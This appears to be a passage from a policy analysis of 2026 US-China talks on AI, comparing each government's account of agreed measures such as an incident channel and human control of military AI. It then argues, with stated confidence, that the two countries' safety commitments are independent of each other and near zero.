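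Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Commerce Department's new chip restrictions. According to Xinhua, Trump called for cooperation in farm products, energy and super intelligence, and the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules for AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes.

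| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Does it limit AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | No |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | No |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Possibly |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, according to Bessent | Not mentioned | No |
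| Limits on compute or open release | None announced, and Trump rejected slowing down | None announced | No |
| Inspection | None announced | None announced | No |
| American chip controls | Excluded from the September talks, then tightened | Beijing wants them reopened | Only China's |

As of December 5, neither government had published an account of the exchange planned for November.

### Separate floors or one low floor

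Most of these results are at or near zero, which makes the two possibilities hard to tell apart. The governments would have ended up with almost no restraint anywhere if they had tied every issue to the weakest element, but also if they had treated each issue separately and at least one of them had objected to each limit.

The sequence of events suggests that the floors are separate. China wanted the chip controls reopened and Washington refused to discuss them, but China still accepted the incident channel within days. In November, Washington tightened those controls just before a summit, and Bessent still returned describing an understanding about military AI. If either government had tied progress on safety to the chip dispute, these talks should have stalled.

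There is some evidence for a single floor. The two governments jointly confirmed only that they would talk, and they may have agreed on this because talking commits them to so little. Beijing might be less relaxed about the chip controls if Washington asked it for a real sacrifice, such as keeping model weights closed. Trump's determination to stay ahead could also keep several floors low at once, without any formal link between the issues.

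On balance, the 2026 meetings suggest, with about 70% confidence, that the floors are separate and that most are close to zero. The G20 summit in mid-December could test this. If China confirmed the military understanding there while the chip dispute continued, the case for separate floors would be much stronger. If Beijing refused to discuss any limit until Washington relaxed the chip controls, the weakest-element reading would be more plausible.
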